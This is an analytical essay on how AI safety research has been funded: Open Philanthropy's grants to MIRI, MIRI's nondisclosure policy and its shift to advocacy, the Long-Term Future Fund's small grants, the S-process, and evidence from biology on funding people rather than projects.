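| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers: bad / middling / good | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
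| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both were negative, and one found gaps in the proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed reviews, which remain unpublished |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | The one reviewer was enthusiastic |

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to talk with its researchers. In an email written before the reviews, Yudkowsky explained that he expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with them themselves. He wrote that MIRI was "flailing around" where its solutions looked hard.

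If MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy could learn very little from the test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and that reviewers will be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. An unimpressed review then lowers the 50% only to 47%. If real progress would leave reviewers unimpressed just 30% of the time, the same review lowers it to 25%. The value of the test therefore depends on how often reviewers fail to recognise good work, which MIRI and a sceptic would disagree about.

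A correct forecast doesn't settle that disagreement. Researchers who have had poor reviews before will expect more of them, whether their work is poor or reviewers misunderstand good work. Soares based his forecast partly on reviews MIRI had received from a conference. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't help a funder much either, because trivial ideas also look simple. Still, forecasting bad reviews was more honest than explaining them away afterwards, and it left MIRI open to being wrong. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer reported important problems in a central proof.

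The forecast explained the outsiders' verdict better than it explained the advisors'. Dewey remained doubtful after spending 100 hours on the programme and talking many times with the people who believed in it. A review of five papers could not settle the two questions that Soares thought were behind the disagreement: how hard it is to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

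### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research, and instead gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI had $2.4 million to $2.6 million in reserve and a yearly budget of about $2 million, so the smaller grant limited its growth but did not threaten its survival.

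Open Philanthropy did not fully trust its own assessment. MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy suspected that he might understand the problem better than the others, though he had also worked with MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, support would be especially valuable, since ordinary funders were unlikely to provide it. A funder who took this reasoning too far would reward researchers for being hard to assess. Open Philanthropy set a limit by saying it would probably stop its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the work.

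The grant would also increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI mostly attracted researchers who would not otherwise have gone to leading AI companies, and that the field needed some people who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. This reason for the grant holds even if agent foundations research fails, provided the researchers later do something useful.

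The research might improve as well. Most of the staff were fairly new, logical induction was forthcoming, and in May 2016 MIRI had announced a second programme based on machine learning. But Open Philanthropy was not confident in that programme, because MIRI might have less of an advantage in work that overlapped with standard machine learning. It was also concerned that MIRI's staff, apart from the recently hired Taylor, had very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

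Another reason for the grant was MIRI's past work. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right goals since 2001, when very few others were, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money in recognition. Like a prize, this part of the grant implied nothing about the next year's research, but it showed other people that a funder might one day reward early work on a neglected problem.

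The remaining reasons were smaller. MIRI had inspired other researchers and helped start other projects, it shared Open Philanthropy's values, and it could use money immediately. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them and expected to ask for more of their time. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

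Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 partly as a signal, since this was about what it expected to give the better academic researchers in the field. Most of its reasons for giving that much did not depend on the review of MIRI's papers, but the review determined whether MIRI would get the other $1 million a year.

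### The grant of 2017

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant provided $1.25 million a year in general support, most of what Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI called it by far the largest contribution it had received. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It usually preferred not to go above half, so that the organisations it supported would stay independent.

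The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom at least one close advisor and the machine learning community generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. Its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now had much stronger reason to think that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field since 2016, and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

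Open Philanthropy had a good case for changing its mind on this evidence. The 2016 review included no outside opinion of the result MIRI thought best, and now there was one, from someone with no obvious reason to be kind. MIRI's forecast matters too. In the invented example above, reviewers are impressed 20% of the time when progress is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, so an enthusiastic review raises the funder's estimate that progress is real from 50% to 67%. When good reviews are rare, one good review is stronger evidence than several indifferent ones. A funder hoping for a small chance of a very large success also has reason to consider the most enthusiastic expert's opinion as well as the average one.

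The weight the review deserves also depends on how Open Philanthropy found the reviewer. If ten experts each have a 10% chance of being very impressed by mediocre work, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be. Open Philanthropy had looked for such a person before and failed, but it did not say how many people it had asked. It also did not publish the review or name the reviewer, so other donors could not check whether the reviewer was enthusiastic about the mathematics or about its use in making AI safe. Opinions of the two had differed in 2016, when the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar impressed its outside reviewer much more than it reassured the advisors. In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 10% chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI.

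*How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a critical forum post from 2018, contrasts the long explanation of the first grant with the very short one for a grant more than seven times as large. It also complains that *Logical Induction* had still not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal two years after its release. A shorter version did come out in 2017, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The criticism of the explanation is harder to answer, because Open Philanthropy renewed its support early, based on a review that outsiders could not evaluate. In 2016 it had planned an in-depth reassessment after two years, and had said that it would then want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the work's relevance, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

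Open Philanthropy said it would not generally give a lab so much based on one such review alone, and the older reasons for supporting MIRI still applied. The review justified a higher opinion of MIRI's mathematics and probably a larger grant. It only weakly supported committing three years of funding at two and a half times the previous rate while the advisors' main doubt, about the work's relevance, remained. A one-year increase and two more reviews from experts chosen in advance would have cost little and shown whether the enthusiastic reviewer was an exception.

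Mathematicians have continued to use logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, presents it as a precise way for an agent with limited computing power to update its confidence that another agent will cooperate, while it is still searching for a proof. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction. Work on the grain of truth problem has continued too, including *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), which a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund partly paid for. The enthusiastic reviewer seems to have been right that the mathematics was good, and the sceptical advisors may also have been right, since companies still use other methods to make today's models behave.

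In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years, setting the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its new research, so outside experts had much less to review.

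## MIRI's unpublished research and its turn to public advocacy, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 MIRI had the full-time research staff and steady income that its early supporters had wanted. That November it announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. Two years later it judged that its main line of research had failed, and in 2023 it turned to persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Donors paid for several years of research they could not see, and some of their money later paid for the campaign.

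### Why MIRI stopped publishing

*2018 Update* (2018), which Nate Soares wrote with colleagues, explained both the new research and the new policy. MIRI was seeking what Soares called deconfusion, which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. It confused the best mathematicians of 1700 as much as it confuses a ten-year-old today, but a modern student can learn concepts that clear up the confusion. Soares thought nobody yet had such concepts for "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal.

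The new projects began in 2017 and used software as well as mathematics. Developers build most modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network a little at a time to reduce its errors, and the result is a program that people can hardly read. MIRI wanted a different method that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. Its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, and experimented with alignment problems that they considered deeper than any researchers had tried in software. Soares warned that the work would not be able to sort photographs of cats any time soon. MIRI kept the technical details private.

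Soares also claimed that MIRI could now turn the work of good engineers into research progress, whereas before it had only known how to use an unusual kind of mathematician. If so, extra money would buy more than before, because good engineers are much easier to find.

Under MIRI's new "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them, usually because doing so would help safety in a specific way. The main reason was a long-standing worry at MIRI that its theory might also help people build a more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory doesn't recognise cats in photographs by itself, but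 researchers relied on it to invent the machine learning that does. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble.

Secrecy also seemed to help people think. Soares and some of his colleagues had noticed that they avoided ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and researchers reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Writing for outsiders took time, too, and few outsiders had benefited much from MIRI's papers. Soares compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

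These are respectable reasons, but together they excused MIRI from showing almost anything, since a result might be too dangerous to publish or too immature to be worth it. Soares admitted that outsiders would give MIRI less useful criticism and that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. He expected MIRI to face both drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it could adopt the policy now partly because donors had given it enough money to manage without their scrutiny.

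### Giving without seeing the work

Donors learn very little when a secret project publishes nothing, because a team would publish nothing whether it had made dangerous discoveries or none at all. Donors can send a trusted expert to review the work in confidence, as Open Philanthropy did with logical induction in 2016. Otherwise they have to judge the team by what it does in public.

In April 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7,703,750 over two years, nearly eight times the yearly rate of its first grant to MIRI, in 2016. It wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in its earlier explanations, and a committee again set the amount. It had based many of those earlier views on MIRI's public work, so they were a poor guide to the progress of MIRI's secret projects.

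Together with the rest of a 2019 grant, the new grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget, according to MIRI (2020). This exceeded Open Philanthropy's usual limit of half. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide $1.46 million of the new grant, but Open Philanthropy then ended its partnership with him and other funders covered his share.

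The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from effective altruists, gave MIRI $100,000 in the same month. EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund April 2020 grants and recommendations* (2020) calls MIRI hard to evaluate, partly because much of its research was secret. In MIRI's favour, it cites the team's track record, some good recent hires and a paper on decision theory that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted. One reader objected that a single paper in a couple of years was an extremely low bar, which many doctoral students clear on their own. Another replied that the journal seemed to accept only about 5% of submissions. The paper showed that some of MIRI's staff could satisfy demanding philosophers, but it was hardly evidence about MIRI's largest project, a programming effort that those philosophers had never seen.

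### The bet fails

Eight months after those grants, MIRI announced in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the research it began in 2017 had made too little progress. Soares wrote that the research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In 2018 he had written that nobody on the team expected it to die soon. MIRI had given donors some warning in December 2019, when it described steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

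Soares was not sure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory behind it might have been wrong. A funder would want to know which, because another team should try the idea if it was good and MIRI had mishandled it, but not if the theory was wrong. Because MIRI had published neither the theory nor its attempts, outsiders could not help find the answer, and another group could unknowingly repeat the mistake.

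The slow pace of the research was also part of the problem. Soares described alignment as work with a deadline, so a project that would finish too late might as well stop. Some of his colleagues still had hope for the theory and stayed to try to rescue it, while others moved to new experiments or left. MIRI spent at least $13 million in 2019 and 2020, though not all of it on this research. It also supported work that it published, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the rest.

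MIRI decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. It still received nearly $20 million within five months. An anonymous investor donated cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, by far its largest gift, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, unexpectedly gave a further $4,378,159. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the anonymous gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. By then MIRI had turned to public advocacy.

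MIRI cut its spending from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. During this time its leaders debated with other researchers and looked for a better research plan, but did not find one they believed in. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

### The case for buying time

In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in a 2024 strategy update that MIRI thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI therefore wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they would not yet agree, it wanted them to build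 an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

Bourgon did not think this was likely to work either, but he thought every other plan he knew of was less likely to. People's reactions since the release of ChatGPT had made him slightly more hopeful. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday was.

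A simple model helps to compare advocacy with research. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *a* the chance that someone solves alignment in time if there is a halt, and *b* the chance if there isn't. The chance of a good outcome is then

*h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

Adding one percentage point to *h* improves this by *a* − *b* points, and adding one to *b* improves it by 1 − *h*. For a hypothetical pessimist who puts *h* at 5%, *a* at 50% and *b* at 1%, an extra point on the chance of a halt adds 0.49 points, while an extra point on the chance of solving alignment without one adds 0.95, because the halt will probably never come. So MIRI has to show that a dollar raises the chance of a halt about twice as much as it raises the chance of a timely solution, not just that alignment research will probably fail. For a more hopeful donor, with the same *h* but *a* at 60% and *b* at 40%, the dollar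 would have to raise it almost five times as much.

MIRI's experience is some evidence that it does. Years of research had brought little progress, while a few interviews and articles had done better than expected. But getting attention is much easier than getting governments to sign and enforce a treaty. MIRI's failed research was also an attempt to replace the methods behind today's AI, so it is weak evidence about researchers who work with those methods and can test their ideas on real systems. MIRI had its own reasons for doubting those researchers' approaches, and did so before its project failed.

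The model also shows that a halt is worth nothing if *a* equals *b*, which happens if nobody makes good use of the extra time. Bourgon hoped to gain time for alignment research, but Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first, for instance by running copies of brains on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One reader asked why donors shouldn't fund the enhancement instead. Another answered that it was probably many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. If so, the halt would have to last for decades, which would be much harder to achieve than a pause of a few years.

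Someone at MIRI dissented in a footnote to the same update, supporting a short push for regulation but arguing that MIRI's lasting strength was research. The dissenter thought that regulators needed scientifically sound measurements and safety standards, and that strong technical evidence would do more to persuade government advisers and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". With the pessimist's numbers, that effect would almost cancel the gain from advocacy if each percentage point advocacy added to the chance of a halt took half a point off the chance of solving alignment without one.

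Large funders still pay for research, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving made the opposite bet to MIRI's with its $160 million grant to Resolution.

### Whether donors would pay for advocacy

MIRI did not immediately need to ask donors to fund its new strategy, because it expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. The reserves came largely from the gifts of 2020 and 2021 and a good year for its investments. MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund advocacy. One reader complained that its year-end update gave barely any details of what it had done that year. A member of the communications team agreed, explaining that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and said donors could reasonably wait to give until MIRI made a proper request.

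By the end of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and MIRI's governance researchers had drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but thought it too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. In 2026 MIRI added a channel for AI news and a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance.

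Donors can examine this work much more easily than the secret research, though they still can't easily tell how much it lowers the risk. Sales and interviews show that people have heard the argument, but the aim is an international halt, which governments have not agreed to. If they ever do, it will be hard to work out how much MIRI contributed.

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million after spending about $7.1 million, and it wanted $16 million in reserve, enough for two years at its projected annual budget of $8 million. It budgeted $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. By then its research was mostly on governance, though it still supported a small amount of technical alignment work.

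About 350 donors gave $1,802,437 to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme backed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, added $1.6 million in matching money. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the total as $3,409,437 in one place and $3,402,437 in another, and only the second figure matches the sum of the parts. Either way, MIRI raised about 57% of its goal, though this was still its most successful fundraiser. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals and 195 new donors gave the rest, so a fair number of old supporters accepted the new strategy. MIRI did not report how many past donors had stopped giving.

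In June 2026, MIRI announced two larger gifts that took it well past the goal. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

| When | Source | Amount | MIRI's main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $7.7 million | Unpublished research |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15.6 million | Looking for a new plan |
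| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4.4 million | Looking for a new plan |
| December 2025 | Fundraiser, with matching | $3.4 million | Advocacy and governance |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | Advocacy and governance |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Advocacy and governance |

MIRI said these gifts and the fundraiser had roughly tripled its reserves. It still depends on a few rich people, as the Singularity Institute did. Moskovitz alone gave nearly three times what the whole fundraiser raised. Of the twelve donors MIRI lists as having given at least $500,000, five are cryptocurrency investors or developers. Moskovitz's fortune also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, so he is paying for both alignment research and a campaign whose leaders think that research will come too late. A donor who isn't sure which side is right could reasonably fund both.

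### What MIRI owed its funders

The donors of 2018 to 2021 had no claim to a refund. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, and MIRI's stated purpose, ensuring that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, is broad enough to cover a campaign against building it. But donors who pay for research can reasonably expect to hear promptly if it fails, to learn why, and to decide whether to fund the organization's next project.

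MIRI promptly announced the failure to its donors, with more than a year of Open Philanthropy's grant still to run. Hardly anyone outside MIRI could have contradicted a more cheerful report, so the announcement speaks well of Soares and his colleagues. But it also means that the donors' main protection was the honesty of the people they were paying, and a less scrupulous team could have carried on for years.

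MIRI said much less about why the work had failed, offering three possible causes and no details. That was too little for a project of that size, since even a failed experiment is useful to people who can find out what was tried. MIRI could have asked a few trusted researchers to examine the abandoned work in confidence and report on what had gone wrong, which would have respected its worry about dangerous ideas.

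Donors also had little say in the change of direction. MIRI announced the change openly, but its reserves let it pursue advocacy for more than two years before it held a fundraiser for that work. A large donor can guard against this by making later instalments depend on the recipient's current work as well as on the date. But this gives researchers a reason not to notice that a project is hopeless, because their income depends on continuing it. A funder who wants to hear bad news has to make it safe to deliver, perhaps by promising a year's pay to a team that closes its own project and explains why.

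MIRI concluded that its own research had failed and that nobody else would succeed in time. A funder can usually believe researchers who report that their own project has failed, because they are speaking against their own interest. The second conclusion is more convenient for a team that has just failed, and it was harder for MIRI to judge. Before acting on it, a funder should ask researchers who are still working on the problem, while remembering that they have an interest in the answer too.

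## Small grants to independent researchers

Some funders have spread their money over many individuals, so that each failure costs them little, whereas MIRI's donors put large sums into one organisation for years at a time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020, spread its money this way for nine years. According to EA Funds, which housed the fund, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of roughly $42,000 each. That total is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution in 2026.

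The argument for small grants is that many people who could do good work on AI safety never start. They would have to leave a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising, and many large funders don't make grants as small as $25,000. EA Funds expects most such grants to achieve little and hopes that an occasional great success will make up for the rest. A funder following this plan has to find unusual people without spending much time on each, then notice which of them succeeded.

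### How the fund made its decisions

In 2019 five volunteers ran the fund alongside their full-time jobs. They included Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, and Alex Zhu, who had co-founded a software company. The volunteers recommended grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity responsible for the money, checked that each one was lawful and fitted its charitable purposes. Applicants described what they would do, why it would help and how they would measure the results.

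At first the managers scored the applications and ranked them by total score. Habryka explained in the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) that this favoured projects everyone vaguely liked and nobody was excited about. Halfway through, the managers changed the rules so that each of them could direct 15% of the budget, unless another manager vetoed a grant, and propose uses for a further 45%. The group then combined these proposals until the money ran out. The new method made little difference that time, adding one grant and dropping another.

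The fund's minimum grant was $10,000. Habryka first estimated that CEA spent about $2,000 processing each grant, then accepted that the figure was probably lower. But even a few hundred dollars is a lot to spend on giving someone $1,000. Commenters pointed out that the minimum excluded cheap projects and encouraged people to ask for more than they needed.

Research stipends were often short. The Long-Term Future Fund later published a list of borderline cases, with the details fictionalised, and one was a six-month stipend to continue independent work on AI safety. Recipients had few obligations. In 2019 they had to spend the money "in some fashion" on the project they had applied for and meet CEA's legal conditions. The published decisions set no milestones.

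### The April 2019 round

The fund's managers received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants. CEA paid 21 of them, worth $875,150, according to the fund's final list, *April 2019* (2019). The median grant was $30,000. Organisations received $250,000 of the total, and much of the rest went to forecasting websites, events and community projects. Only four grants, worth $120,000 in total, paid individuals to do technical alignment research.

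Zhu recommended three of the four. Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study how ecosystems survive mutations to learn how an AI might explore safely. Anand Srinivasan was looking for ways to prove what an AI system can and cannot think about. A program that plays Go, for example, may be able to represent positions on the board but not a plan to take over the world. David Girardo was working on the mathematics of abstraction. Zhu gave nearly the same reasons for all three. He liked the direction of their research, and each conversation with them taught him a lot about AI safety. He also disclosed that Srinivasan had co-founded the software company with him.

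Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of all three men's work. MIRI received $50,000 in the same round, and one of its researchers had recommended Girardo. All three men were doing "deconfusion" research, the kind MIRI favoured, so MIRI's researchers could judge whether they were doing it well but could not give an independent opinion on whether it was useful.

The fourth researcher, Alex Turner, was a doctoral student looking for a formula to measure how much an AI changes its surroundings, so that a machine told to make paperclips would stop at a few thousand. Habryka thought this was very unlikely to solve the main problems of alignment, but he recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had publicly reviewed mathematics textbooks, started on parts of the problem before he felt fully prepared, and asked for criticism early. Habryka also relied on other researchers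 who thought better of the work than he did. Readers had much more to judge here than in Zhu's write-ups, because they could look up what Turner had written.

Much of the criticism concerned grants that had little to do with research, such as $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to contestants at mathematics olympiads. A private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided on the grant. Critics also objected to how the managers chose people. Habryka had said that he often rejected applications with plans that seemed good because he did not have time to assess the applicants. He acknowledged that this probably skewed the grants towards people the managers had already dealt with. One reader called this very unfortunate, and another suggested judging proposals without knowing who had written them.

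Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with the recipients of about six of the 14 grants he had written up. When he didn't know an applicant, he could rely on a recommendation from someone he trusted or a record of good judgement in online discussions. He thought working on a problem with someone for a few hours revealed far more than an interview, in which applicants try to look as competent as possible. That is a good reason to use personal knowledge where it exists, but it doesn't help a capable stranger. Later that year, a reader noticed that most of the people funded for independent AI safety research seemed to have little or no online presence.

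Habryka estimated that checking a stranger properly took an extra 5 to 10 hours, and he expected the average grant to do harm if nobody made such checks. For 50 serious applications, that would take 250 to 500 hours. A critic answered that two people working full time for a month was reasonable for distributing nearly $1 million. At $85 an hour, the rate a commenter derived from Habryka's own figures, the checks would have cost at most $42,500, less than 5% of the round. Habryka replied that very few people had a record of good judgement about such grants, and nearly all of them had other important jobs. This explains why the fund could not easily hire more managers, but an assistant could have conducted interviews and called referees, and Habryka was already considering this.

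### Whether the grants worked

When a reader asked how the fund would follow up on its grants, Habryka said the managers had no time to do so. They would look closely at a past grant when its recipient applied for another, and he expected many recipients to reapply. This method overstates the success rate if successful recipients are more likely to reapply. Suppose the fund pays 20 people and ten do well. If eight of those ten reapply but only two of the others do, the managers see an 80% success rate when the true rate is 50%.

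One commenter tried to evaluate the round by counting the grants that other donors would have missed. The commenter found 20 such grants, worth $673,150, among the 23 recommendations, or 16 without the four most disputed. This is evidence that the managers were finding people whom larger funders overlooked. The count cannot show whether those people did anything useful, and a fund that paid applicants at random would also do well on it.

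The fund continued to make grants of similar size. *August 2019* (2019) announced $415,697 for 13 recipients, an average of about $32,000. A comment under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) explains that one manager compared each proposal with an imaginary grant just good enough to fund. If a proposal cost three times as much as that grant, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three of them. This keeps decisions consistent, but a manager who misjudges how much good the imaginary grant would do will misjudge every proposal compared with it.

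The fund closed in 2026. Its managers gave their reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders were now making many small grants in AI safety, and the managers had other work they thought would do more good. Grants to individuals, which were part of the fund's purpose, had also been among the most legally awkward for CEA, and the lead manager had begun to avoid proposals that would be hard for CEA to process.

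About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which will mostly make grants below $150,000. It has a full-time team, whereas the old fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research or running organisations. Full-time staff should have more time for applicants they don't know and for follow-up, though they may have less firsthand knowledge of the work. The new fund has promised quarterly reports on what it pays for and why. Giving What We Can, which had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund for donors, wrote in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it could not rely on that evaluation for a new team with a different scope.

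### Regranting and the S-process

Committees tend to reject applicants whom one member loves and the others don't understand. Regranting avoids this by giving one person a budget and letting that person decide alone. Manifund gives these budgets to people who know the field, though it checks that each grant is lawful. Proposals usually appear on a public page where anyone can comment. A regrantor can act within days on knowledge that nobody else has. But a bad project can get funded because one regrantor likes it, and that regrantor may be a friend of the applicant. The Long-Term Future Fund was partly a regranting scheme under its revised rules of 2019, which included a veto to stop the worst mistakes.

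Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund combines several people's judgements without requiring them to agree. In its procedure, the S-process, each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do if given to each applicant. The value usually falls as an applicant receives more, since the first $10,000 may pay for essentials and the third $10,000 for conveniences. A program then simulates the recommenders taking turns, each giving the next portion of money where they estimate it would do the most good.

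Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $40,000 to divide among a theorist, a programmer and a student in $10,000 increments. The numbers are invented.

| Applicant | Recommender | Value of first $10,000 | Value of second | Value of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Ana | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Theorist | Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Programmer | Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Programmer | Ben | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Student | Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
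| Student | Ben | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to the theorist, then Ben gives $10,000 to the student. Ana's best remaining choice is to give the theorist another $10,000, which she values at 8, and Ben's is to give the programmer a first $10,000, which he values at 7. The theorist ends up with $20,000 and the others with $10,000 each. If Ana and Ben had averaged their numbers instead, the theorist and the programmer would have received $20,000 each and the student nothing, because Ana's zero would have lowered the student's average to 4.5.

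Ben can't get more money for the student by multiplying all his numbers by 100, because the program never compares his numbers with Ana's. He might still gain by rating an applicant low if he expects Ana to pay for that applicant anyway.

Funders decide how much to trust each recommender. A funder who trusts Ben three times as much as Ana gives him three of the four turns. The programmer then gets $20,000 and the others get $10,000 each. When several funders want to support the same applicant, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving. If one is giving $3 million and another $1 million, they pay $30,000 and $10,000 of a $40,000 grant.

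Funders have used the S-process to distribute more than $100 million. In 2026 Habryka started Lightcone Commons, a platform that runs on it, with a first round of $15 million to $25 million. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's last $2.8 million was to go through this round, so Habryka was helping to direct the old fund's money to a platform he had founded. Lightcone waived its 5% fee. A reader approved but said fees were the smaller issue, because the field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The S-process limits one biased recommender's influence, but it gives little protection if all the recommenders know the same people.

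### Evidence from biology

The best evidence on funding people instead of projects comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists on two kinds of grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research organisation, supports scientists for five years, often renews that support, and urges them to take risks. If it does not renew a scientist's support, it pays for two more years. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lasts three to five years, has more specific aims, and ends at once if the NIH does not renew it.

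The study followed 73 scientists, whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chose between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. It compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. MIT News reported when the working paper came out that the HHMI scientists produced twice as many papers among the most cited 5% in their fields, and three times as many among the top 1%. The keywords describing their work were also about 10% more varied, a rough sign that they were exploring new subjects.

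The advantage looks smaller against a second comparison group, 92 scientists with MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to highly promising projects. The Howard Hughes scientists produced about as many papers in the top 5% as this group did, and 50% more in the top 1%. The grants were not assigned at random, so part of the difference from the prize winners may come from Howard Hughes choosing better scientists. The remaining difference suggests that patient funding helps most with rare, outstanding results, which funders of alignment research also hope for.

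The Howard Hughes Medical Institute could safely offer freedom because its biologists had already done excellent work. When a newcomer has little to show after a year, a funder can't tell whether they are exploring a hard question or have no ideas. The biologists also worked in a field with established methods, where citations gave a rough measure of success. And the institute offered several things together, so the comparison cannot show whether freedom alone would have been enough.

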